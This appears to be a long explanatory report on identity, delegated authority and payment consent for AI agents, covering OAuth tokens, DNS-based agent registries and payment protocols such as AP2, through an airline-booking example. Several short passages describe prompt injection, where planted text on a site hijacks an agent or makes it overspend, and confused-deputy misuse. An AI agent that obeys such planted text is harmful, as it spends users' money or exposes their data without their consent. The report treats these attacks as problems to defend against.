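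The proposal is an individual draft. Minutes of a June 2026 OAuth meeting (IETF, 2026) mention an instance identifier "separate from class identifier". They also record a question about whether the group could simply adopt the identities that WIMSE, another IETF group, is designing for software that runs across several systems. The two groups held a joint session in San Francisco in November. Flanagan says the session included a discussion of the assumptions behind client identifiers, not a dispute between two camps. In her view, OAuth's engineers have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it.

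Flanagan adds that a service may not need to identify the agent at all. If the airline can check that an agent has authority to book one flight for at most 400 euros, it may not have to know which copy of the agent is making the request or who gave the authority. This seems right for deciding whether to accept the request, but it helps less after a fault, when the airline wants to know whether the agent that overpaid today also overpaid yesterday.

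### An agent copied a thousand times

Suppose Max tells his agent to hold an airline seat, then makes a thousand copies of it that each hold one. An ID that names the model or the product is the same for every copy, and also for Ana's agent if she uses the same operator. If the ID names the session instead, each copy gets its own, so the airline sees a thousand agents that have each done something harmless.

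The airline cares about the person behind the holds. Of the five candidates, only Max's account with the operator covers all thousand copies and leaves Ana out. Linking each copy to the original session would work nearly as well, but Chan and colleagues concede that a user can avoid such links by pasting the same instructions into new sessions. An operator could look for similar inputs across one user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues would reserve this for high-stakes uses because it is invasive.

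The account also fails if Max opens a thousand accounts. The operator would then need something harder for Max to multiply, such as a verified identity document or a payment card. A DID does not help, since Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid DIDs and copy models at negligible cost. If Max gives each copy its own key, he has a thousand valid identifiers. If he copies the key along with the agent, all thousand copies can prove ownership of the same identifier, so the airline cannot tell from it how many copies exist.

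If the thousand copies instead each serve a different honest customer, and a prompt injection hijacks one copy, the airline needs the session ID to stop that copy without interrupting the other 999.

### An agent whose model changes overnight

Suppose the operator replaces the model behind its shopping agent while Ana's session is still open. Her account, the product's name and the operator's signature all stay the same. But the new model may be easier to fool with planted text, so earlier test results no longer describe the agent. An airline that relied on those results needs an ID that changes with the model. It also needs a fixed ID to follow up faulty bookings, so that complaints from before and after the replacement can be linked to the same agent.

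The two-part identifier in *IDs for AI Systems* could serve both purposes. Chan and colleagues say that the system half should change when the model does, and the operator could leave the session half unchanged. McGuinness keeps the instance ID constant and records the model separately. The attester has to issue fresh evidence when the main model changes, but if the agent renews a token without fresh evidence, the new token repeats the old information. The operator may also send individual steps to other models without updating the record.

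All of this depends on the operator declaring the change, because the airline cannot hash a model whose weights it never sees. Ramil and colleagues want to catch secret replacements by comparing an agent's behaviour with its description. In their example, an agent's documentation lists a response time under 200 milliseconds, but measurements over thirty days give 220. The check flags the mismatch, but the cause might be a malicious replacement, gradual drift or a busy server. More measures, such as how often the agent refuses requests, would improve the test. However, an airline that sees an agent for two minutes while it buys a ticket has little behaviour to measure.

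### A subagent at another company

Ana's agent might also hand the fare search to a specialised agent at another company, and that subagent might book the wrong flight. The airline receives a request signed by the second company, with a session ID from that company, where Ana has no account.

The airline has to find out which software made the mistake and whose trip it was. It needs both the subagent's session ID, to identify the software, and a link back to Ana's session or account with the first operator, to identify her.

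McGuinness's proposal records such links inside the access token. A subagent presents its own evidence, and the token keeps the entry for the agent that created it, so a compromised agent cannot remove itself from the record by creating others. But the proposal guarantees this only for steps that follow its rules, and it adds no rules for links between companies, which depend on whether the companies trust each other's records. The IETF draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that two organisations will generally have no prior agreement covering the interaction. If the second company omits the link, the airline has to ask it who the customer was, and the answer may be the name of another AI company. Delegation chains address the separate question of whether the first agent had the right to pass on Ana's authority.

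### An agent at home with no operator

Finally, suppose Ana downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may copy, and uses it to run a shopping agent on her own computer. No company issues her agent's ID or keeps records of its sessions. The model's hash is the same for everyone who downloaded that release, and anyone can copy the name of the software.

Ana can generate a key and make her own DID. The airline would recognise the key on her next visit, which is enough for a returning customer with a good record. A self-made DID is little use against Max, who can run the same model and generate a new key after each fraud.

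Chan and colleagues leave this case to future work. They worry that if sites demanded IDs, people like Ana would have to use an operator or lose access. They mention Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues website certificates automatically, as a possible model. Its certificates show that the applicant controls a domain but don't identify the applicant, and an equivalent for home agents would probably have the same limit.

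Here the airline cares about Ana herself. No operator account exists to link the agent to her, but her airline account can do so if she has one and gives her agent an access token for it. Otherwise the airline would need identity binding through a bank, a government wallet or another intermediary that knows who she is.

### Registries of agents

Several groups are building shared systems where anyone could look up an agent's name. Two of the best developed use the domain name system, which already links website names to the people and companies that register them.

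Identity Digital (2026) launched DNSid in April through its Innovation Labs division. Vint Cerf, co-designer of TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocol, joined the division's advisory council in July, shortly after leaving Google. Identity Digital advertises DNSid as a birth certificate for agents. It argues, according to Domain Name Wire's *Identity Digital to offer birth certificates for AI agents* (2026), that an agent may have one identity in a company's login system and another with its cloud provider.

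*DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026), submitted to the IETF, proposes giving each agent a domain name, such as `billing-agent.acme-corp.example`. A record under that name gives the domain of the "accountable entity", the person or organisation that registered the agent and is responsible for it. The record also gives the locations of both parties' public keys, the agent's current status and a log of its history. The accountable entity signs the record. The first log entry must have signatures from both the accountable entity and the agent, so a company cannot claim somebody else's agent as its own.

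The log exists because domain records show only the present. Suppose an agent signs a financial report and its owner then shuts the agent down. Months later, an auditor trying to find out who was responsible may discover that the domain has a new owner. The log would show who owned the agent when it signed, which key it used and whether the owner had revoked that key. An owner can give an agent a new DNSid, but its history starts empty, so Max could use one to drop a bad reputation but not to acquire a good one.

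DNSid doesn't identify individual customers. If an operator hosts agents for its users, Ihsanullah names the operator as the accountable entity and relies on the operator's own records to show which user was involved. For Ana's purchase, an airline would learn roughly what it learns from Web Bot Auth, plus a lasting history. The draft also prefers a separately registered domain for each agent, which would benefit a company that runs domain registries.

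The other system is the Agent Name Service (ANS). According to Huang's *Analysis of Agent Name Service Frameworks*, GoDaddy, which sells domain names, released a test version in November 2025. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced in June that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard. The project's website still describes the specifications as drafts (Agent Name Service, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*).

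An ANS name, such as `ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com`, combines a software version with a domain. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) describe a registration authority that checks who controls the domain, issues certificates and records each event in a log that nobody can rewrite. Every change to the software requires a new version number and certificate. In the overnight case, an airline could therefore check which version the operator had declared and when, but not whether that version was running. The ANS name would be the same for all customers using one version, so it would not distinguish Ana from Max.

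These projects have competitors. For example, *Agent Identity Registry* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry for everything from cloud software to robots. An ID helps only if the site receiving it can recognise it, so several incompatible registries could leave an airline little better off than it is now.

### Identifiers for legal entities

A domain name may not be enough for a bank or a court, which needs to know who is bound by a contract or can be sued. Finding the person behind a DNSid may take a request to the domain registrar or a legal order. The financial industry already has a more direct identifier for companies, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that leads to a public record of a company's registered name and address. GLEIF, the foundation that oversees the system, also has a digital version, the vLEI, which lets a company prove its legal identity cryptographically.

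An operator could attach its LEI to its agents' IDs, but DNSid's current draft does not allow this. It accepts only a domain name for the accountable entity and leaves other identifiers to future versions. With an LEI, the airline would know which company to pursue over Ana's ticket without first finding out who owns a domain. The LEI would not identify Ana, who is a private customer, or the session that booked the wrong fare. Max could also register a company and obtain an LEI for it. The airline would then know the company's registered name and address, but not whether it could repay a fraud.

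## Proof of delegated authority

An airline may know which operator, session and registered company are behind a booking without knowing whether Ana asked for it. Delegation is a user's grant of limited authority to an agent, which may pass part of that authority on to other agents. To prove delegation, the agent must give the airline evidence that Ana granted the authority and a description of what she authorized, which the airline can compare with the booking.

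### Acting as Ana and acting for Ana

An agent that uses Ana's password or a copy of her login session impersonates her, and the airline sees only Ana. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) explains that impersonation is easy to build because the developer only has to pass the user's token to the agent. But an attacker who takes control of the agent also gets all of the user's permissions. The attacker could plant text on a travel site that makes Ana's agent spend her frequent-flyer points, even though she only wanted it to buy a ticket.

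Impersonation also makes disputes harder to settle. In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025). The report points out that services often log an agent's actions in the same way as the user's own. If Ana later denies buying the ticket, the airline's log will look the same whether she or the agent bought it.

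Harm can occur without an attacker. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical physician whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as having a physician's abilities and opens a patient record that includes a video assessment, but the agent can read only text. It makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had identified the visitor as a text-only agent, it could have asked a person to watch the video.

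South and colleagues want a service to be able to verify three things that a password does not establish: that its visitor is an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person permitted the action.

### How OAuth records a grant

OAuth is nearly two decades old. When Ana connects her assistant to her airline account, it works as follows:

1. The assistant sends Ana's browser to the airline's login page, along with the assistant's client identifier and a list of the permissions it wants.
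2. Ana logs in, reads the list and approves it.
3. The airline's authorization server, the program that issues its tokens, sends a one-time code back to the assistant through Ana's browser.
4. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token. It also has to reveal a secret value that it created in step 1, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it.

Permissions in OAuth are traditionally short labels called scopes, such as `bookings.write`. A label like this cannot express "one flight for at most 400 euros". A later extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets the assistant request permission with separate fields for the action, the route and the price limit.

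An ordinary token may not distinguish the user from the agent. South's OpenID report recommends tokens that identify both, with the user in the `sub` (subject) field and the agent in the `act` (actor) field. The airline can then log that the assistant bought a ticket for Ana.

### Ana's flight through two agents

Suppose Ana's assistant finds a return flight from Berlin to Lisbon for 370 euros and leaves the booking to a specialised subagent. The airline's authorization server issues one token to the assistant and a narrower one to the subagent. The main fields might look like this:

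| Field | Assistant's token | Booking subagent's token |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The airline's authorization server | The airline's authorization server |
| `sub` (subject) | Ana | Ana |
| `act` (actor) | The assistant | The subagent, with the assistant listed inside as the previous actor |
| `aud` (audience) | The airline's search and booking services | The booking service only |
| Permissions | Search fares; book one return flight to Lisbon for at most 400 euros | Book one return flight to Lisbon for at most 370 euros |
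| `exp` (expiry) | Friday at midnight | Ten minutes after issue |
| `cnf` (key) | The assistant's public key | The subagent's public key |

The subagent sends its token to the booking service and signs the request with its private key. The booking service checks that the airline issued the token for this service, that the token has not expired, and that the signature matches the key in the token. It then compares the booking with the permissions. If planted text causes the subagent to try to pay 520 euros, which is over the limit, the booking fails because the comparison doesn't depend on the subagent's reasoning. The airline must still enforce the limit, and South and colleagues describe this reliance on the receiving service as a possible point of failure.

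The assistant obtains the subagent's token through OAuth Token Exchange, a standard from 2020. It presents its own token to the authorization server and asks for one with less authority. Under the standard, the airline may base its decision only on the current actor and the token's main fields. The list of previous actors is just for information. The authorization server writes that list, and the assistant doesn't sign its own entry.

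At each step the new permissions should be a subset of the old ones, a rule that engineers call scope attenuation. If *P* stands for a set of permitted actions, then

*P*(Ana) ⊇ *P*(assistant) ⊇ *P*(subagent).

The rule is necessary but doesn't limit total spending. If the assistant gave ten subagents tokens for 370 euros each, every token would be narrower than its own, yet together they could spend 3,700 euros. *Provable Authority* (2026) addresses this problem for organisations. Its protocol checks the agent against the same record of authority that governs the organisation's human delegates. It then reserves the amount against both the per-transaction and overall limits before issuing a single-use credential. The reservation is a single indivisible step, so two subagents cannot both spend the last 370 euros.

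### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server at every step. This gives the airline central control and makes tokens easier to cancel, but the calls take time. For looser networks of agents, South's OpenID report suggests tokens such as Macaroons and Biscuits, whose permissions the holder can narrow without contacting the server.

A Macaroon relies on a keyed hash, a function *H* whose output nobody can compute without the key or work backwards from. The airline has a secret key *K*. It gives the token a serial number *n*, computes

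*t*₀ = *H*(*K*, *n*),

and sends *n* and *t*₀ to the assistant. To add the restriction *r*₁, "at most 370 euros", the assistant computes

*t*₁ = *H*(*t*₀, *r*₁)

and gives the subagent *n*, *r*₁ and *t*₁, but not *t*₀. The airline knows *K*, so it can repeat both calculations when the booking arrives and compare the result with *t*₁. The subagent can add another restriction by using *t*₁ as the next key. It cannot remove *r*₁, because it would need *t*₀ and cannot recover it from *t*₁. Biscuits achieve a similar effect with public-key signatures, which other companies can check without knowing the issuer's secret.

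The drawback is that delegated permission is hard to cancel. By the time Ana withdraws the assistant's permission, the assistant may already have passed narrower tokens to agents unknown to the issuer. South's OpenID report calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved. One partial remedy is the Shared Signals Framework, through which companies send each other security alerts, such as notice that a grant has ended. Another is to limit how many times an agent can use a token. If Ana's token is good for one booking, a late cancellation costs her at most one ticket, whereas an agent with an unlimited token could make hundreds of bookings before the token expired.

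### Where the chain breaks between companies

The example so far is easy because the airline issues and checks both tokens. Suppose instead that the operator records Ana's grant and issues the first token, a travel company runs the subagent, and the airline has no agreement with either. The draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation*, submitted to the IETF, notes that often only the issuer's own policy stops a later step from granting more authority than an earlier one. An outsider can't confirm from the token alone that the authority was narrowed, so the airline would have to take the travel company's word that Ana's limit was 400 euros.

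South's OpenID report describes a financial adviser's agent that needs data from a client's bank, an investment platform and a credit agency, where no single login provider covers all three. Under one IETF proposal, the agent would exchange its token from the first company at the second company's authorization server for a local token that still identifies the original user and client. But the second company's server has to trust the first company's server, so the method suits business partners better than an airline and an operator it has never dealt with.

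Chains also break because developers take shortcuts. Cerbos' *Multi-hop delegation for AI agents, and how the consent chain gets lost* explains that the easiest one is to forward a token unchanged. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to outside tools, forbids its servers to accept tokens meant for another service. A server that ignores this rule can become a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own broad privileges for a caller that lacks them. For example, the travel company's subagent might hold tokens for thousands of customers, and Max might trick it into using Ana's.

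Other steps may not use OAuth at all. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer at cred.ninja, asked an IETF group in May 2026 for guidance on chains in which one step relies on cookies, API keys or a company's own session tokens. If the subagent reaches the airline through a browser that is already logged in, the airline receives a cookie and no record of the earlier steps, even if the assistant and the travel company recorded them carefully. This is probably the most common gap in the record for consumer agents, since they often use web pages designed for people.

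A site might respond by forbidding agents to pass authority on. In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, Karp, a veteran designer of delegation systems, argues against such bans. An assistant that cannot issue a narrower token can still give its own token, with all its authority, to the subagent. The airline would then mistake the subagent for the assistant, so the ban could produce the impersonation that delegation is meant to replace.

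### A delegation signed by the user

South and colleagues propose a way for Ana to prove her grant to a service that did not issue it. They build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth in which a login provider such as Google tells other services who has logged in. Their design uses three tokens:

- **User ID token:** The provider signs it to identify Ana, as in an everyday login.
- **Agent-ID token:** It identifies the agent and can also describe its abilities, its limits and its links to other systems.
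- **Delegation token:** Ana signs it to authorise the agent. It contains hashes of the other two tokens, the permissions, and an expiry time or an address for checking whether she has cancelled it.

Ana logs in to the provider and registers her agent there, though the operator could register it in the background. She then signs the delegation token, and the agent presents it to the airline. The airline verifies all three tokens and compares the hashes. If Max attaches Ana's delegation token to his own agent, the hash of his Agent-ID token will not match.

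In practice, software run by the operator or the login provider would probably sign for Ana, because few people manage a signing key. Her signature would then show that somebody approved the grant through her account, but it would be weaker evidence that she had read it.

South and colleagues acknowledge that Ana might also have to sign in separately for each service, and that the login provider could see which services her agents use. The researchers suggest verifiable credentials as an alternative. An agent can present these signed statements directly to a service, revealing only the facts the service needs. OpenID Connect already has well-tested methods for renewing and cancelling tokens, but developers would have to rebuild these for credentials.

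Ana also has to state the agent's limits in a form a computer can enforce. South and colleagues consider ordinary language too imprecise and recommend strict rules about the resources an agent can reach, such as files, accounts or services. A language model could draft the rules for the user to correct. In their example, a user allows access to folders for "projectAlpha" but not to financial folders, and the model converts this instruction into a list of permitted and forbidden folders.

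Ana's request for "a flight to Lisbon under 400 euros" would become a destination, a number of tickets and a price limit. She would have to notice if the draft left out the baggage fee. South and colleagues warn that users may miss such errors, that planted text could make the model write broader rules than the user wanted, and that rules can become outdated. They leave testing these translations to future work, so they offer no evidence yet that users would catch the mistakes.

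The same method could work between agents. A project-management agent might ask an accounting agent for financial data and describe its permissions in plain English. The accounting agent would reply with a precise interpretation, such as read-only access to two columns of a dataset, and log it. Either the user or the project-management agent could approve this interpretation. Approval by the agent is faster, but it means one language model is checking another's interpretation of what a person meant.

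### How far the existing standards reach

South's OpenID report concludes that current OAuth standards work well when an agent stays within one organisation and its user is present. For instance, an employee's assistant can look up a customer and update a project plan because the company controls the logins, tools and permissions. The standards work less well when the agent crosses company boundaries, continues for days after its user has left, or serves several people at once.

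Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reach a similar verdict after reviewing about 80 sources. They rate both OAuth 2.0 and MCP as partial solutions. OAuth 2.0 handles one step of delegation well but not a chain of several. SAML, an older standard for company logins, fails because it assumes a person at a browser. They also doubt the OpenID report's method for approving unusual actions, which sends a request to the user's phone while the agent continues with other work. They argue that people can't answer these requests as fast as agents would make them.

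Their survey identifies five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes:

- semantic intent verification
- accountability in recursive delegation, where agents delegate to further agents
- the integrity of agent identities
- opaque governance and weak enforcement
- operational sustainability

Otsuka and colleagues argue that more engineering alone will not close these gaps. This seems right about intent, because a 370-euro flight to Lisbon with a nineteen-hour stopover would satisfy every field in Ana's token and still not be what she wanted. The claim is less convincing for recursive delegation, because token exchange and Macaroons already provide ways to narrow authority over several steps. Much of the remaining work is getting companies to agree on formats and on whose tokens to trust.

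Many organisations do not even use the existing tools. According to figures the survey cites, only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. To trace which agent acted for whom, organisations with shared keys need to fix key sharing first, which is an easier problem than recursive delegation.

The OAuth group has begun to reconsider its assumptions. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, describes a series of online meetings in September and October 2026 about authorization that changes during a task and software that acts with less human involvement. She cautions that the group has not necessarily adopted the proposals it discusses.

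### Workloads or delegates

Engineers disagree about whether to treat an agent as a workload or as a delegate. A workload, such as a nightly payroll program, is a running process with its own credentials. A delegate gets its authority from a person.

The workload approach has the more mature tools. In SPIFFE, a standard for workload identity, control software inspects a process and issues it a short-lived certificate, so developers don't have to store a permanent API key that somebody could steal. In their survey, Otsuka and colleagues rate only SPIFFE and the IETF's related WIMSE work as ready for production. South's OpenID report predicts that companies will start by treating agents as ordinary service accounts with added information about the model and its version.

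Some agents also run with no user present. An agent that sets up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits may work for weeks, and it should not stop when the manager who started it logs out. Zitadel's *AI Agent Identity* argues that existing identity practices are enough for agents if they are applied without the old shortcuts. An auditor needs a record of the grant of authority when an agent has standing authority of its own, or of the delegation chain when it acts for a user.

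In *On-Behalf-Of*, van Leeuwen (2026) objects that an agent working under its own identity holds the combined permissions of everyone it serves. A company's travel agent might need access to 500 employees' itineraries and passport numbers. A junior employee could then ask it for the chief executive's travel plans, and the database would receive the request from an agent with permission to read them.

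Red Hat's answer is to allow only what both the user and the agent have permission to do:

*P*(allowed) = *P*(user) ∩ *P*(agent).

Under this rule, the junior employee cannot use the agent to get data that she could not get from the database directly. Block has built a similar system for its own services. It records which user's authority is being used, which software is doing the work, and which part of that authority the software may use. Each service decides whether to allow the request.

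Workload credentials are also of limited use to outsiders. Otsuka and colleagues note that these credentials authenticate the container a program runs in but do not guarantee what the program will do. SPIFFE works because a company can inspect its own machines, but the airline cannot inspect the operator's machines.

But it isn't always clear whom an agent is acting for. In another example from the OpenID report, a chief financial officer puts an agent in a chat channel to answer questions. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, and it may reveal salaries to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them. To be safe, it should use only the permissions that everyone in the channel has, but the report finds no popular protocol that supports this.

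Li (2026), in *Agent identity architectures*, concludes that no single architecture can govern delegated, bounded and autonomous agents alike. One token can also combine the two approaches, with a workload credential establishing who belongs in the `act` field and the user's grant determining `sub` and the permissions. For Ana's purchase, the airline needs her grant, whatever credentials the agent has. An agent that adjusts the airline's own fares overnight acts for no customer, so a workload identity with a fixed budget or price range makes more sense.

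### One account behind a shared agent

All these schemes require operators to cooperate, and most also require the site or a login provider to change its systems. Bryan Becker's position paper for Cloudflare, dated 5 November 2026, argues for new standards and offers sites some controls in the meantime. It lists 14 problems that agents create for sites, including disputed purchases, and argues that sites bear almost all the costs.

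Rijo reports that the paper is based on what Cloudflare calls the Intermediation Principle. The principle holds that the business relationship between users and sites, and each party's security responsibilities, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". A site should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a user who sends an agent, just as if she had come in person. The agent and its operator must be accountable too, because an agent can do things no person could, such as working around the clock on many tasks at once. Under the principle, if the airline lets each customer hold two seats, Ana should not be able to get twenty by sending an agent.

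The principle sets a requirement without specifying a protocol, and it leaves open how much the airline may learn about Ana. The paper adds a four-level scale of user identity. A scale suits the airline better than one fixed requirement, since people can search for fares without logging in but must give a name to fly. Cloudflare has also announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take the work to standards bodies, though Rijo notes that Cloudflare has not named its members. Cloudflare's customers include both sites and operators, so it has a commercial interest in standards that make intermediaries easier to trust.

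Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026), published the day before the paper, announced that customers can already see which personal agents visit their sites and manage their access. The Hashed User ID is the control most relevant to Ana and Max. According to *Follow the thread* (2026), Cloudflare generates these IDs at its edge, the servers that handle requests before they reach a site, and security teams use them to investigate and block abusive accounts.

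The airline can use the IDs to block Max's account while Ana, who uses the same operator, continues to book. Because Cloudflare generates the ID, the airline doesn't need a token or a user identifier from the operator.

The ID helps the airline recognise an account, but it doesn't prove what the account's owner permitted an agent to do. If Max steals Ana's password and gives it to his agent, the airline will see activity on her account and may block her. An ID tied to accounts is presumably also of little use before an agent logs in.

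### The IETF session on traceability

Tokens help the airline decide whether to accept a booking. After a dispute, an investigator also needs to know what each agent did, and the evidence may be spread across several companies. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for an exploratory meeting on the problem.

A draft published the same month, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), proposes that companies add evidence to their ordinary logs, including records of interactions between agents, references to evidence about the software involved, and receipts from a public log. An auditor could then reconstruct the chain from the user's intent to the final action, including changes in delegation and decisions about authorization. For Ana's flight, the auditor could trace the booking from her instruction, through the assistant's handover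 to the subagent, to the airline's decision to accept it.

Other engineers questioned whether the IETF needed a new group. In the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Thomas Fossati saw considerable overlap with OAuth, WIMSE and other work. Kühlewind herself told the OAuth group that the project would probably depend on that group's work on authorization and delegation. The IETF declined her request on 6 July.

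The meeting went ahead in San Francisco in November. The IETF agenda barred presentations of particular solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion about what a working group should cover. Kühlewind had ten minutes to explain the architecture, including the difference between logging and auditing. Three other speakers presented use cases: agents working for individual users, agents setting up cloud services for companies, and the auditing of audio and text.

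An audit trail would help most if Ana and the operator disagreed about her limit. A receipt from a log that nobody can rewrite could show that the operator had not changed the recorded limit after the dispute began, but not that the operator had recorded her instruction correctly.

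## Proof of consent in agent payments

Ana's bank sees an ordinary card payment, not the access token the airline issued to her assistant. If she later denies agreeing to the purchase, the bank and the airline need evidence of what she wanted. Google, the card networks and several technology companies have designed records that could supply some of that evidence.

### What a card number leaves out

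A correct card number shows that the buyer had the card's details. Banks could treat this as some evidence of consent because, as AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains, payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. An agent with a stored card breaks that assumption. The bank receives the same number whether the cardholder approved the flight, the agent misread the travel dates or a thief copied the card.

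The bank can ask Ana to confirm a payment in its app through 3-D Secure, the card industry's system for checking online buyers. This helps if she is available, but an agent waiting overnight for a cheaper fare would have to wake her. The confirmation also normally covers only the amount and the merchant, so she could confirm 370 euros to the airline without noticing that the agent had picked the wrong week.

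Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance (the industry body behind passkeys), says three things have limited support today: authority delegated to software, lasting consent that machines can read, and verifiable evidence of what a user intended. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025, is meant to provide all three.

### AP2 when Ana approves the final basket

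Version 0.1 of AP2 had three mandates, one each for the user's intent, the cart and the payment. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, has two. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the items, and the Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them. The specification of UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, describes the Checkout Mandate as protecting the business and the Payment Mandate as protecting the funds.

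AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles. In Ana's purchase, the operator's software is the shopping agent and the airline is the merchant. Her digital wallet is the credential provider, which releases a payment token limited to one purchase. The airline's payment processor collects the money. The fifth role, the trusted surface, is the screen on which Ana reads and approves the mandates. It must not use a language model, because AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. One company can play several roles, so the operator might also run the wallet and the approval screen.

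If Ana is present, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent finds a return fare of 370 euros. The airline signs a record of the checkout, with the flights and the price.
2. The agent picks a card from Ana's wallet and drafts a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate.
3. The trusted surface shows her both. She approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks it and issues the payment token.
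5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the airline. The airline compares the mandate with its current checkout and asks the processor to collect the payment.
6. The processor checks that the Payment Mandate belongs to this checkout. It returns a signed receipt, and so does the airline.

A hash links the records. Both mandates contain *H*(*c*), the hash of the airline's signed checkout *c*. If the airline replaces *c* with a more expensive checkout *c*′ after Ana approves, *H*(*c*′) will not match the value in either mandate, and the purchase fails. For the same reason, a thief who copies her Payment Mandate cannot use it for another basket.

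If Ana already has a digital credential from her bank or another issuer, the trusted surface signs with her key. Otherwise, the operator signs with its own key after its app has collected her approval, and the airline has to decide which operators it trusts to do this honestly.

### AP2 when Ana is absent

Suppose the cheapest fare today is 450 euros, and Ana tells the agent to buy when it falls to 400 or less. She can't approve a specific purchase yet, so she approves "open" mandates, which set limits instead. Her open Checkout Mandate might allow one ticket from a list of acceptable flights on any of three airlines. Her open Payment Mandate might allow a payment of up to 400 euros to those airlines from one card. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows.

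On Thursday night the fare drops to 370 euros. The airline signs a checkout, and the agent drafts "closed" mandates for this exact purchase, signs them with its own key, and presents them together with the open mandates. The wallet checks the amount, the payee and the card, while the airline checks the flights. None of these steps requires any action from Ana.

| Record | Who signs if Ana is present | Who signs if Ana is absent |
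|---|---|---|
| Checkout, with flights and price | Airline | Airline |
| Open mandates, with Ana's limits | Not needed | Ana's key or the operator's |
| Closed mandates, for this purchase | Ana's key or the operator's | The agent's key |
| Receipts | Airline and payment processor | Airline and payment processor |

The agent shows each party only the limits that party needs. The airline learns that it is on Ana's list but not which competitors are. Her price limit is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the wallet and the payment processor, so the airline can quote a fare without knowing she would have paid 400 euros.

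The limits work better for shoes than for flights because AP2 describes acceptable items by their identifiers. An agent would have to list every suitable flight in advance. Developers can define new kinds of limit, such as a route with a range of dates, but a company that does not recognise a limit must treat it as unmet. The airline can then return an error that sends the agent back to Ana so that she can approve the basket herself. The absent mode may therefore lose its main advantage for unusual requests until the travel industry agrees on its own vocabulary for limits.

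AP2's documentation defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50. If an agent wrote Ana's limit in euros and the wallet read it in cents, the wallet would apply a hundredth of the limit she set.

An agent could also use an open mandate to buy several tickets. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse the mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous attempt, and asks operators to enforce this in code that the language model cannot influence. Wallets and card networks may reject duplicates but don't have to. Version 0.2 does not yet cover passing a mandate to a second agent, such as the booking subagent that Ana's assistant used earlier.

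### Visa and Mastercard

Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Visa approves agents, and an approved agent signs its requests in the same format as Web Bot Auth. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the protocol also includes a process for validating the agent's intent and further signatures that help the merchant recognise the consumer and take payment. The airline could then learn that an approved agent had come to buy, link the visit to Ana and receive the payment data.

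The airline has to rely on Visa's vetting, not the signature, to judge how far it can trust that agent. The agent makes the signature, so the airline has only the agent's claim about what Ana wants. AP2 adds an approval from Ana or her operator, but leaves merchants to decide which agents they trust. An airline could reasonably use both protocols.

Mastercard's Agent Pay also registers agents. According to Legal Context Protocol, an independent website, a registered agent pays with an "agentic token" in place of the card number, and merchants can accept the token through ordinary card fields. The token limits what a thief gains by copying the payment details, but it does not record Ana's instructions.

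Mastercard later introduced Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, and announced that it would build the scheme into Agent Pay. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, a draft specification numbered 0.1, describes a credential in layers. The card issuer signs the first layer, which links Ana to her card and lasts about a year. Ana signs the second, which contains her limits. The FIDO Alliance describes the complete record as joining the consumer's verified identity, her instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction. Ana has to pass a biometric check before the agent can buy.

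Verifiable Intent resembles AP2, but it ties the instructions more firmly to a cardholder whom a bank has identified. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, classify it as dispute evidence that cannot prevent a bad purchase. That classification may be too narrow, because merchants can also use the record to decide whether to ask for another confirmation before completing a sale, as The Paypers reported.

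### Limited tokens and nameless payments

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe designed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) to work with merchants' existing checkout systems. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the merchant keeps the authoritative record of the checkout, and the agent pays with a token limited by amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and time. Ana's token might allow a payment of up to 370 euros to this airline, for this checkout, within ten minutes.

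Such a token is nearly useless to a thief, and it gives the bank firm evidence of how much the agent was allowed to spend and where. But it does not record that Ana wanted to go to Lisbon, so in a dispute over the destination, the airline would need the operator's log or a record of the screen where she confirmed the order.

x402 requires even less information. It builds payment into ordinary web requests and takes its name from status code 402, "Payment Required". Suppose Ana's agent wants a five-cent report on past fares:

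1. The agent requests the report.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its payment terms.
3. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached.
4. The server, or a company acting for it called a facilitator, verifies and settles the payment, and the server delivers the report.

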